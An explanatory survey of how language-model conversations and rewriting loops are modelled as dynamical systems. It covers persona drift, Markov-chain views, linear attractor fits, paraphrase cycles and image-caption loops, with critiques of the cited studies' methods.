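# Dynamical-systems models of persona drift and conversational attractors in language models

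## Conversations as dynamical systems

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Over a long conversation, their replies can change character even though the model's parameters stay fixed. A model's persona is the character it presents in its replies, either the default its developer trained into it or a role assigned in a prompt. Persona drift is the gradual movement of the replies away from that persona over a conversation. For example, a model told to play a brusque pirate may sound like an ordinary helpful assistant some turns later. Conversations can also tend toward particular endings. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe the best-known case, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which two instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 move from discussing philosophy to thanking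 each other and then to exchanging symbols.

Several groups have used dynamical systems to describe how language models change over a conversation. A dynamical system consists of a description of the current state and a rule for what comes next. The approach is appealing because the rule for one step can be applied repeatedly to calculate the state after fifty. For conversations, the results depend heavily on how the state is described.

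### How a reply becomes input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, as a reference case. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens, the most it can take into account at once. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

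A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. A token $w$ with score $z(w)$ is drawn with probability proportional to $\exp(z(w)/\tau)$. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and it makes the output a fixed function of the input, apart from variation caused by the hardware.

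In a chat, the application's operator can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that often includes a persona, before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, each reply then "becomes part of the input for the next turn", along with the system prompt and all earlier messages. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so by default the application resends the entire conversation with every request. A developer can write the earlier replies in that history instead of using the model's, which lets an experimenter start a conversation from any point.

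Each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, and this feedback loop underlies everything else described here. If a reply is slightly warmer than the system prompt specifies, the next may be warmer still, or the system prompt may bring it back to that level.

### States, rules and attractors

The state $x(t)$ is a dynamical model's description of the conversation at turn $t$. It can be the full text, an embedding (a vector of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together), or a single score for how well a reply fits the assigned persona. A transition rule $F$ gives the next state, $x(t+1) = F(x(t))$. A random term at each step, called noise, accounts for whatever $F$ leaves out. In a chat, noise covers the random draw of tokens and often the user's choice of words. The drift rate is how much a measured property changes per turn.

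A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself. A limit cycle is a loop of states that repeats. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, rephrase a sentence over and over with greedy decoding, and found a cycle of length two. "We begin with a prologue" became "We start with a prologue", and then "We begin with a prologue" again.

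An attractor is a state, cycle or region that trajectories (sequences of successive states) from many different starting points approach and then stay in. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl stays still, but a slight nudge makes it roll away. A marble at the bottom of an upright bowl is at an attractor, because it rolls back after a nudge. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points from which trajectories reach it. A system can have several attractors, each with its own basin, in which case where a trajectory ends up depends on where it starts.

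The standard tool for modeling systems that involve chance is the Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose every reply is either formal or casual, and a formal reply follows a formal one with probability 0.9 and a casual one with probability 0.3. If 75% of conversations are in the formal state now, then $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$ of them will be in it next turn. These proportions, 75% formal and 25% casual, are the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged, although each conversation keeps switching between the two states.

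### The whole context as the state

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) showed that a language model is exactly a Markov chain if the state is the entire content of the context window. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, there are $T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$ possible contexts, a finite number of order $T^K$. Each step appends one token to the context and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The model's output probabilities are the transition probabilities, and they depend only on the current context because the network has no access to anything earlier. The argument works for any architecture that generates text one token at a time.

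Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny network on a string of 40 binary digits, with $T = 2$ and $K = 3$, so that they could display the whole chain. This gives $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ contexts and a 14-by-14 matrix of transition probabilities. The six contexts of one or two digits are transient, meaning that the process leaves them and never returns. The eight three-digit contexts form a recurrent class, and the process moves among them from then on. The chain has a single stationary distribution, which is the same for every prompt. The chain reached it in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

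This result does not prove that conversations of ordinary length with one model all end up in the same place regardless of the persona the prompt assigned. Until the window is full, every context is transient, because each is longer than the one before. The current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, so a fifty-turn chat of 20,000 tokens never comes near the recurrent class.

The convergence bound is no help either. After $n$ tokens, Zekri and colleagues bound the distance of any transition probability from its stationary value by

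$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in $K$ steps. For $n$ between $K$ and $2K$ the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, which any pair of probabilities satisfies. Beyond that it barely improves. There are $T^K$ full contexts that the process could be in $K$ steps later, their probabilities add up to one, and so $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed $1/T^K$. Zekri and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ to illustrate convergence, which is enormously larger than that ceiling for any real vocabulary and window.

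Real chats also differ from the idealised chain. Applications keep sending the system prompt instead of letting it drop out of the context window. For very long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. Common sampling settings give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the stationary distribution may no longer be unique.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it has no randomness. With finitely many contexts, the process must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from there it repeats forever. Pakniyat proves that greedy trajectories are ultimately periodic in this way. Strict fixed points and limit cycles therefore exist in language models, though reaching one could in principle take as many steps as there are contexts.

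The size of the chain also makes it useless for forecasting. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero transition probabilities, against $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Any one long context appears too rarely for anyone to estimate what follows it by counting. The alternative, running the model forward from a given context, amounts to holding the conversation and seeing what happens.

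### What a smaller state loses

Every usable dynamical model therefore works with a reduced state, which usually lacks the Markov property. If the states of a Markov chain are sorted into groups, the sequence of groups is guaranteed to be a Markov chain only when all the states within a group have the same probability of moving to any given other group. Transcripts rarely meet this condition. Suppose two conversations have a persona score of 0.6 at turn 10. In one, the score has fallen steadily from 1.0 since the start. In the other, it had fallen to 0.3, and the user has just reminded the model of its role. A dynamical model whose state is the score has to make the same forecast for both, although there is no good reason to expect the same score at turn 11.

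Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this loss in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They reduced each turn to a yes-or-no label, such as whether the model had refused to answer. When they extended the chain to longer histories, the labels from two and three turns back still mattered. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports something similar inside the network. The hidden state of a single token, the vector of activations that the network computes for it, is not enough to describe where the process is. The paper reports that the effective state is spread over the whole context, and that a sliding window over recent hidden states recovers only part of it.

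Reduced states can still be useful. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) uses states much coarser than the full generated text and finds that, at that level, agents built on language models often behave like a system in equilibrium. One can also expand the state to include the last two or three turns and treat the effect of earlier turns as noise, though this requires estimating more parameters. How much the lost memory reduces predictive accuracy has to be tested, since a score that ignores nearly all of the transcript might still predict the next score quite well.

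### A linear example

The simplest reduced model has one score and a straight-line rule. Suppose that a judge rates every reply from 0 (no trace of the persona) to 1 (fully in character), and that the scores follow

$$x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + 0.1 + \text{noise}.$$

To find where this settles, leave out the noise and look for the score that the rule maps to itself: $x^* = 0.8x^* + 0.1$, so $0.2x^* = 0.1$ and $x^* = 0.5$. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the rule gives

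$$x(t+1) - 0.5 = 0.8\,(x(t) - 0.5) + \text{noise}.$$

About 80% of the deviation from 0.5 remains after each turn. This fraction, the slope of the line, is called the carry-over, and a smaller carry-over means faster convergence. After $n$ turns, a fraction $0.8^n$ of the original deviation remains on average, so the deviation halves after $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8$, or about 3.1 turns.

A conversation that starts fully in character, at 1.0, has expected scores of 0.90, 0.82, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.66 over the next five turns, and 0.55 after ten. One that starts at 0.1 has expected scores of 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30 over the next three, so the same rule makes a strong persona fade and a faint one strengthen. The expected change per turn is $-0.2\,(x(t) - 0.5)$, so drift is fastest at the beginning and slows as the score approaches 0.5. Individual conversations keep fluctuating because each turn adds new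 noise. If the noise is independent from turn to turn with standard deviation $\sigma$, the scores eventually vary around 0.5 with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}$, or about $1.67\sigma$.

For a slope $s$ between 0 and 1 and an intercept $b$, trajectories settle at $b/(1-s)$, the attractor location. The half-life of a deviation depends only on the slope and equals $\ln 0.5/\ln s$.

| Slope | Intercept | Attractor location | Half-life (turns) |
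|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.025 | 0.83 | 22.8 |

At a slope of exactly 1, there is no attractor, and the score moves by $b$ per turn on average until it reaches the end of the scale. When the slope is just below 1, the attractor's location is hard to estimate. In the bottom two rows of the table, an error of 0.02 in the slope shifts the location from 0.50 to 0.83. With a slope of 0.95, the average conversation covers only about a third of the distance to its attractor in eight turns, and a straight line would fit those turns nearly as well. Short experiments on slow drift can therefore measure the early drift rate reasonably well but leave the attractor's location very uncertain.

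### Users, copies and rewriting

Experiments differ in what goes into the next input, and the difference affects what kind of attractor is even possible.

A user's messages come from outside the system and change the rule that determines its next state, so any state the conversation settles into depends on both the user and the model. A persona that stays stable through a list of trivia questions may fade quickly with a user who keeps asking how the model feels. Experimenters often replace the user with a fixed list of questions or a simulated user, which makes runs comparable but also makes the results depend on the questions or simulated user they chose.

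Self-interaction, also called self-play, is a conversation between two instances of the same model. Nothing enters from outside after the opening message, and both sides share any tendency the model has. As in a conversation with a user, the transcript grows at every turn, so the full text never repeats until the context window overflows. Any settling therefore has to appear in a reduced state, such as tone, topic or embedding.

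In a transmission chain, each call to the model receives only the previous call's output and a fixed instruction, such as to rephrase it, so there is no growing transcript. Geng and colleagues describe each step as a probability distribution over the next sentence given the current one, with the model, instruction and decoding settings held constant. The latest text is therefore a Markov state, and because it is short, exact repeats and strict cycles are easy to observe. Results from such chains do not automatically apply to chats, because a chat keeps the original system prompt at the top of every input, whereas a chain permanently loses whatever the latest text leaves out.

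### Strict and loose attractors

Mathematicians have never settled on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, reviewed the rival versions and found "no agreement as to the most useful definition". Most of them required some form of stability, so that trajectories starting close to the attractor stay close. Milnor dropped this requirement and kept two conditions. First, the set of starting points whose trajectories end up in the attractor must have positive measure, so a randomly chosen starting point has some chance of leading to the attractor. Second, no smaller closed set may attract essentially the same starting points, so every part of the attractor is needed.

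Without the stability requirement, an attractor can have nearby points that first move away from it. On a circle, for example, the rule $\theta \to \theta + 1 - \cos\theta$ moves every point forward except $\theta = 0$. All trajectories converge on 0 from behind, but a point just past 0 travels around the whole circle before it approaches 0 again. The strict definitions all describe behaviour as time goes to infinity, and Milnor's also includes a condition on starting points.

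Work on language models often uses "attractor" more loosely, to mean a common ending. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between copies of one model and found that each model's final replies clustered in a separate region of embedding space. They call these regions "attractor-like basins" and state that the term is an analogy. They use "basin" for the region where conversations end, whereas in mathematics it means the set of starting points that lead there. They also treat wherever a conversation stood at its last turn as its end.

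Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, explicitly redefines an attractor as the centre of a cluster, meaning a stretch of consecutive texts whose embeddings stay close together. Under this definition, a trajectory can leave an attractor. In one run of 50 rewriting steps, the clustering procedure found one cluster over steps 0 to 18 and another over steps 21 to 50. It found five clusters with a tighter tolerance and a single cluster with a looser one. Tacheny acknowledges that embeddings are a projection of the text, not the true state space, and that 50 steps cannot establish long-run stability.

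The loose sense is fine as long as nobody draws strict conclusions from it. Conversations may end alike simply because they all began alike, or because the experiment stopped while they were still changing. To support the strict sense, an experimenter would have to start conversations in widely different ways and run them well past the point where they seem to settle. To show that the attractor is also stable, the experimenter would have to push some conversations away from it and see whether they return. All of this is feasible because an application can submit any conversation history to the model.

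### Prediction and description

A dynamical model can fit a set of conversations without predicting anything. Almost any sequence of scores yields a slope and an intercept, and if the slope is between 0 and 1, the formulas give a half-life and a location. For example, if the scores are independent random draws around 0.5, so that no turn influences the next, the fitted slope will be near 0 and the location near 0.5, which looks like extremely fast convergence. A simple process like this is a null model, which shows what the measurements would look like if the claimed effect were absent.

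Any dynamical model of conversation can be tested on conversations it was not fitted to. One test is whether it predicts the drift rate. Another is whether it predicts the attractor's location, preferably from the early turns alone, or for a persona or starting point absent from the fitting data. The results can differ, since a model may predict the rate accurately but not the location. Each prediction can be compared with a simple baseline. For the rate, the baseline is a forecast that the next score will equal the current one. For the location, it is the average endpoint of the conversations already collected.

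## What happens to text that a model rewrites again and again

Transmission chains are the simplest case for a dynamical model because the latest text is the whole state. Apart from chance, forecasts fail only because researchers lose information when they reduce the text to a score, or because they choose the wrong rule for how the score changes.

### Fifty retellings

Researchers who study human culture sometimes pass a story along a line of people to see which features survive. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this with language models. They gave a model a human-written text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it to create a new text, or continue it. Each output went to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes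 of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts for every model and instruction, or 1,800 chains in total.

The starting texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Each text in a chain got four scores. A classifier rated its toxicity from 0 to 1, and a word-list tool rated its positivity from −1 to 1. The Gunning-Fog index estimated its difficulty as the years of schooling a reader needs to understand it. The fourth score was its length in characters.

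One starting text was an angry comment by a Vietnam veteran disowning someone who had mocked the veteran's combat record. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was still a message breaking off a friendship, but shorter and politer. After 50 rounds of writing a new text inspired by the previous one, it had become a paragraph praising authentic relationships. After 50 rounds of continuing the text, it was a farewell to a dead friend.

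Across the experiment, toxicity fell quickly, and scores clustered near zero. Positivity mostly kept its original spread under rephrasing and changed more under the looser instructions. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. Results after a single step often predicted later results poorly. For one starting text, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic than the Mistral chains.

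### A line from the first text to the last

For every combination of model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the score of the starting text against the score after 50 steps and fitted a straight line,

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0.$$

They then assumed that the same line would connect step 50 to step 100, step 100 to step 150, and so on. This is the linear model from the previous section with 50 rewrites counted as one step. If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the scores converge on the attractor location $I/(1-s)$. Perez and colleagues call $1-s$ the attractor's strength. It equals 0 when all of the original deviation remains and 1 when none does.

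If the line for positivity had $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$ (made-up values), the location would be $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and the strength would be 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 should then reach 0.06 after 50 steps, 0.32 after 100 and 0.43 after 150. Only the first forecast falls within the length of the experiment.

Strength is also a poor measure of speed, because it reflects the combined effect of 50 rewrites. If a fraction $r$ of the deviation remains after each rewrite, the slope over the whole chain is $s = r^{50}$.

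| Carry-over per rewrite | Half-life (rewrites) | Strength over 50 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 0.39 |

A property can have a strength close to 1 whether it stops depending on its starting value almost at once or only after dozens of rewrites, so the measure only distinguishes between slow processes.

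The extrapolation is also weak because the line runs from a human text to a machine text, while every later block would start from a machine text. If the first rewrite makes a one-time change, such as removing insults that never come back, extending the line past step 50 will give wrong results. Starting the fit from the first generated text would avoid this.

### What changes the pull

The instruction had a large effect. Continuing a text gave strengths 0.22 to 0.42 higher than rephrasing it (95% credible interval), and taking inspiration from it fell in between. Part of this difference comes from the design. The model had to output only the new text when it continued a story, so the original was gone after one call. To isolate the effect of freedom, Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to take inspiration from a text while making changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". More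 freedom increased strength for every property except length.

Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Attractors were weaker in Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. In Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature strengthened the attractors when the model was told to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it, but not when it was told to continue the text. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a restrictive instruction less restrictive but has little effect on an instruction that is already open-ended.

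They also compared the base versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B, trained only to continue text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models had a lower attractor for length and a higher one for difficulty, so their chains moved toward shorter, harder prose. Fine-tuning also strengthened the attractor for toxicity and weakened the one for difficulty. It can therefore change where a long chain ends up as well as a model's first answer.

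The locations are less certain. For positivity, the statistical comparison found a lower location for Llama 3 8B than for four of the other models, and higher locations for the two looser instructions than for rephrasing. It found no differences for difficulty or length, but it had little chance of detecting any. The 95% intervals for differences between models or instructions are 5.2 to 5.6 units wide. The standard normal priors that Perez and colleagues used in their analysis of strength would give a width of about 5.5 without any data.

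### A forecast from ten steps

Perez and colleagues tested their method's predictions by refitting the lines using only the first ten steps of each chain, then comparing the predicted locations with the scores after 50 steps. They judged the match by eye from a grid of plots and gave no error figures. In their reading, the scores had moved toward the predicted locations, and the final spread appeared to reflect the predicted strength. One predicted location fell outside the plotted range.

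Movement in the right direction is weak evidence for the prediction, because a trend visible after ten steps will meet that standard unless it reverses. A stronger test is whether the average score at step 50 is closer to the predicted location than to the average at step 10, which is the baseline forecast of no further change. The linear model also implies how far the scores should have moved. If the slope over ten steps is 0.8, the slope over 50 should be $0.8^5$, or about 0.33.

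The comparison also used the same chains for fitting and checking, so it shows how well a fitted line predicts the later course of a chain that has already begun, but not how well it would do on a new text. However, Perez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 starting texts on Llama 3 8B and got similar strengths and locations, which suggests that the estimates do not depend much on the original 20.

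### How noise can look like attraction

All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had a slope between −1 and 1, so each had an attractor by this definition. But chains without any lasting pull would probably have produced the same result.

Suppose that a text's positivity score is the sum of its real tone, which rewriting preserves, and random noise from its wording, which every rewrite replaces with new noise. If the variance across starting texts is 0.20 for tone and 0.05 for noise, the expected slope of the final score on the initial score is $0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8$. The method would then find an attractor with a strength of 0.2 at the average score of the starting texts, even though no text's tone changes.

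The choice of starting texts makes this more of a worry. For each property, Perez and colleagues found the lowest and highest scores in a collection, marked out five evenly spaced values between them, and picked a text close to each. Texts with extreme scores are especially likely to owe part of the score to an accident of wording, so their scores tend to fall back toward the middle after a rewrite. Limits on the scale have a similar effect. A toxicity score that wandered at random between 0 and 1 would eventually lose all trace of its starting value, and the fitted slope would approach zero. (Equations for drift in conversations face related artefacts.)

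This null model is easy to distinguish from real attraction. If only accidents of wording change the text, the slope is 0.8 after one, ten and 50 rewrites, whereas a steady pull keeps shrinking it. Perez and colleagues fitted lines at both ten and 50 steps, so their data could show which explanation is right.

The null model cannot explain some of the results. Accidents of wording cannot shift the average score or narrow the spread of scores, but both changes occurred for toxicity. The evidence for an attractor is therefore good for toxicity, but much weaker for a property like positivity under rephrasing, where the scores largely kept their original distribution.

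### Two peaks and sudden jumps

The positivity scores of both Llama 3 models split into two peaks as the chains progress. A straight line with a slope below 1 has only one fixed point, so it cannot describe this split.

Suppose four starting texts have positivity −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and every chain ends at either −0.9 or 0.9, with a 70% chance of staying on the side where it began. The average endpoint is −0.36 for the negative texts and 0.36 for the positive ones. The fitted slope is 0.54, the attractor's strength is 0.46 and its location is 0. The method would therefore predict a neutral text, although no chain ends there. If the chains always stayed on their own side, the slope would be 1.35, and the method would fail to detect either of the two attractors.

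A rule with two attractors has to be curved, with an unstable fixed point between them that separates their basins. The peaks alone don't show whether Llama 3 follows such a rule, because the chains might be switching back and forth between the peaks. Starting many chains near neutral and following each one could show which is happening.

Mistral-7B departed from the linear pattern in another way. In one of its chains of continuations, about an inclusive version of the board game xiangqi, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step. By step 45 the text consisted of hashtags with short descriptions. In such chains the text suddenly grew much longer, and when it shrank again it returned to its earlier length. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis and discuss the episode separately. Removing them is reasonable for estimating an average, but a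 forecast of where an individual chain will end needs to allow for jumps.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Scores can settle while the wording keeps changing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and found that each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In a longer passage about Australia, the odd rounds mention "fair compensation" and "lively shopping areas", while the even rounds have "fair pay" and "vibrant shopping districts". From the third round on, the two versions alternate with small variations.

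To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance $d$, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score is $1 - \bar{d}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, starting with the third text.

A score of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds before. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B only 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a grid of the distances between all pairs of rounds is better evidence for a cycle. The grids show a checkerboard pattern, in which texts from odd rounds are close to each other, as are texts from even rounds.

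Wang and colleagues trace the cycle to two properties of the task. Paraphrasing is invertible, meaning that if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B. Models also produce some wordings more often than others, and repeated rewriting reinforces this tendency. Once a chain reaches two highly probable wordings, each is the likely output when the other is the input. The instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from returning the input unchanged, so the shortest available cycle has two steps.

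Their measurements of perplexity, which is low when a model can predict a text well, fit this account. Early in a chain, each paraphrase was easy to predict from the one before it but hard to predict from the one after it. This difference soon disappeared, and both directions became highly predictable. Wang and colleagues leave open why the reverse direction becomes predictable too.

Changing the state gave stronger evidence. When the model received the previous paraphrase as well as the current text and was asked for a text that differed from both, the chains fell into cycles of three. This follows from the explanation, since the two most recent wordings are ruled out and the one before them becomes the best remaining choice.

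Tests on other tasks are harder to interpret. Repeated translation between English and Chinese scored 0.87 and switching between informal and formal style scored 0.65, but both tasks return to the same language or style every second step by design. Polishing a text, which has no built-in alternation, scored 0.86.

The cycles were hard to break. They persisted with prompts chosen at random from a set of four, with four models taking turns, and at temperatures up to 1.5. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. A prompt requiring varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67. Even with that prompt, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 between an ordinary paraphrase and its source.

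In every round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and carried the most probable one forward, which probably strengthened the cycles. This selection made the procedure closer to greedy decoding than its temperature of 0.6 suggests. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the periodicity.

### Chains that keep finding new sentences

Geng and colleagues compared greedy decoding with ordinary sampling. They took the first sentences of 150 film scripts, 150 book summaries and 150 BBC news stories, and counted a repeat only when a whole sentence recurred exactly. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Under sampling at temperature 0.7, they took much longer to repeat.

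The decoding method made a large difference when Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly rewrote the sentence "We begin with a prologue." With greedy decoding, it soon alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. With sampling, it had produced a 36-word sentence by step 50, in which the prologue offers background information and lays a solid foundation for later events. The prompt required the model to preserve all the original meaning and lose no context, so a phrase added by chance at one step became part of the meaning to preserve at the next. Qwen2.5-7B kept switching between "begin" and "start" even with sampling.

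Geng and colleagues then ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps.

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences after 50 steps (mean) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Distinct sentences after 500 steps (mean) | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at most 3 distinct sentences in the last 50 steps | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Chains with a never-before-seen sentence in the last 50 steps | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
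| Error of the fitted Markov chain on the second half | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Error of reusing first-half frequencies | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The last two rows come from a test on held-out data. For each chain, Geng and colleagues treated each sentence that occurred at least five times in the first half as a state, usually about ten in all, and grouped all other sentences into a single "tail" state. They estimated the transition probabilities between these states, calculated the stationary distribution, and compared it with how often the states occurred in the second half. The error is the total-variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to make two distributions equal. The fitted chain did worse than assuming that the first-half frequencies would continue.

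The Markov chain had little chance of beating the baseline. Over a long run, a process enters each state about as often as it leaves it, so the state frequencies in the first half are close to the stationary distribution of the transitions counted in that half. Geng and colleagues also added half a count to each possible transition to avoid zeros, which makes the distribution more even. A Markov chain fitted this way can beat the baseline only when it forecasts something other than the rest of the run it was fitted on, such as a run from a different starting sentence.

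The fitted chains predicted return times with some success. In a stationary chain, a sentence with probability 0.1 should come back every ten steps on average. Such predictions correlated at 0.53 to 0.73 with the gaps in the second half (on a logarithmic scale), although the earlier frequencies alone would give nearly the same predictions.

However, the transition matrices imply much faster convergence than the real chains show. A matrix's second-largest eigenvalue acts as the carry-over, and in these chains it averages between 0.59 and 0.70. At 0.70, a deviation from the stationary distribution halves in about two steps and is practically gone after 20, yet the real chains were still producing new sentences after 450. The mismatch more likely comes from the tail state, which treats hundreds of different sentences as interchangeable, even though a chain that has wandered far from its usual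 sentences returns to them less readily than one that has just left. Geng and colleagues instead read the eigenvalues as a sign of slow convergence.

When each state was a whole paragraph, exact repeats were rare within 50 steps, though individual sentences often returned. In one set of paragraphs, "Suddenly, the ghost appears" occurred 41 times. Exact recurrence becomes a less useful sign of settling as the text gets longer.

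### The instruction and the regime

Tacheny compared paraphrasing with an instruction to depart from the input, running two loops with a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B. Both loops started from a sentence about the power of music to connect people across cultures and generations. One prompt asked for a slightly more natural version with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

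In the rewriting loop, similarity between consecutive sentences ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, on a scale calibrated against human judgments, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. The meaning still shifted in places. For example, "generations" had become "time zones" by step 50. In the negation loop, similarity between consecutive sentences mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny's clustering procedure found no stable region at any setting and classed the loop as exploratory, meaning it wanders without settling.

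The experiment shows that changing the prompt can completely change a loop's behaviour, even with the same model. It is weaker evidence about attractors. Contraction means that trajectories from different starting points move closer together, but Tacheny reports only one starting sentence. The measurements might also have missed a cycle in the negation loop. The clustering procedure requires consecutive texts to be similar, so it would find no cluster in a loop that alternated between a claim and its opposite. Comparing each text with the one two steps earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the loop alternated in this way.

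A rewriting loop may also lose information before it settles. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translate a sentence into French and back. The first round trip changed "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter" to "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter". The rest of the sentence then alternated between a "mix" and a "mixture" of emotions, but the present tense did not return in the 19 rounds they show. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion builds up over repeated steps in more complicated translation chains, depending on the languages involved, and that careful prompting can reduce it.

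### Images and captions

Loops that pass through pictures lose information faster, because each caption leaves out most of what is in the image. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. Each description, at most 50 words long, became the prompt for the next image. They made 700 runs of 100 cycles each, one for every combination of 100 starting prompts and seven temperatures. An automated search had selected the prompts to be as different from one another as possible.

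One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night, and Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

They pooled the 700 final captions and sorted them into 12 groups. That number is rough, because their clustering method divides any set of captions into groups, even unrelated ones, and separate analyses of each temperature mostly gave 15 to 20. Some groups are also broad, such as sports and action scenes or food and domestic life. It is more telling that, among the 100 final captions at temperature 0.9, unrelated prompts repeatedly led to the same bridge, the same lonely tree and the same room with three tall windows.

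The distance measurements are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. Captions quickly drifted to a cosine distance of 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting point and stayed there. But the average distance between the starting prompts was 0.90, so a caption that had lost nearly all connection with its origin would level off at about this value whether or not it converged. The distance between successive captions also became steady after about 20 cycles, at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, but this doesn't show convergence either, because a random walk can also have a steady step size.

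The same problem affects *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), which reports that consecutive images in a similar loop generally had similarities above 0.75 from the second iteration onward. The paper treats this as rapid convergence and uses a single iteration for its main experiments, but small changes between consecutive images can still add up to a large change over many iterations.

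To check whether the outcome depended on their choice of models, Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair from 40 starting prompts. The images again ended in clusters of generic scenes. The captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variance in step size, which reflects how fast the images drifted, while the image generator accounted for only 0.2%.

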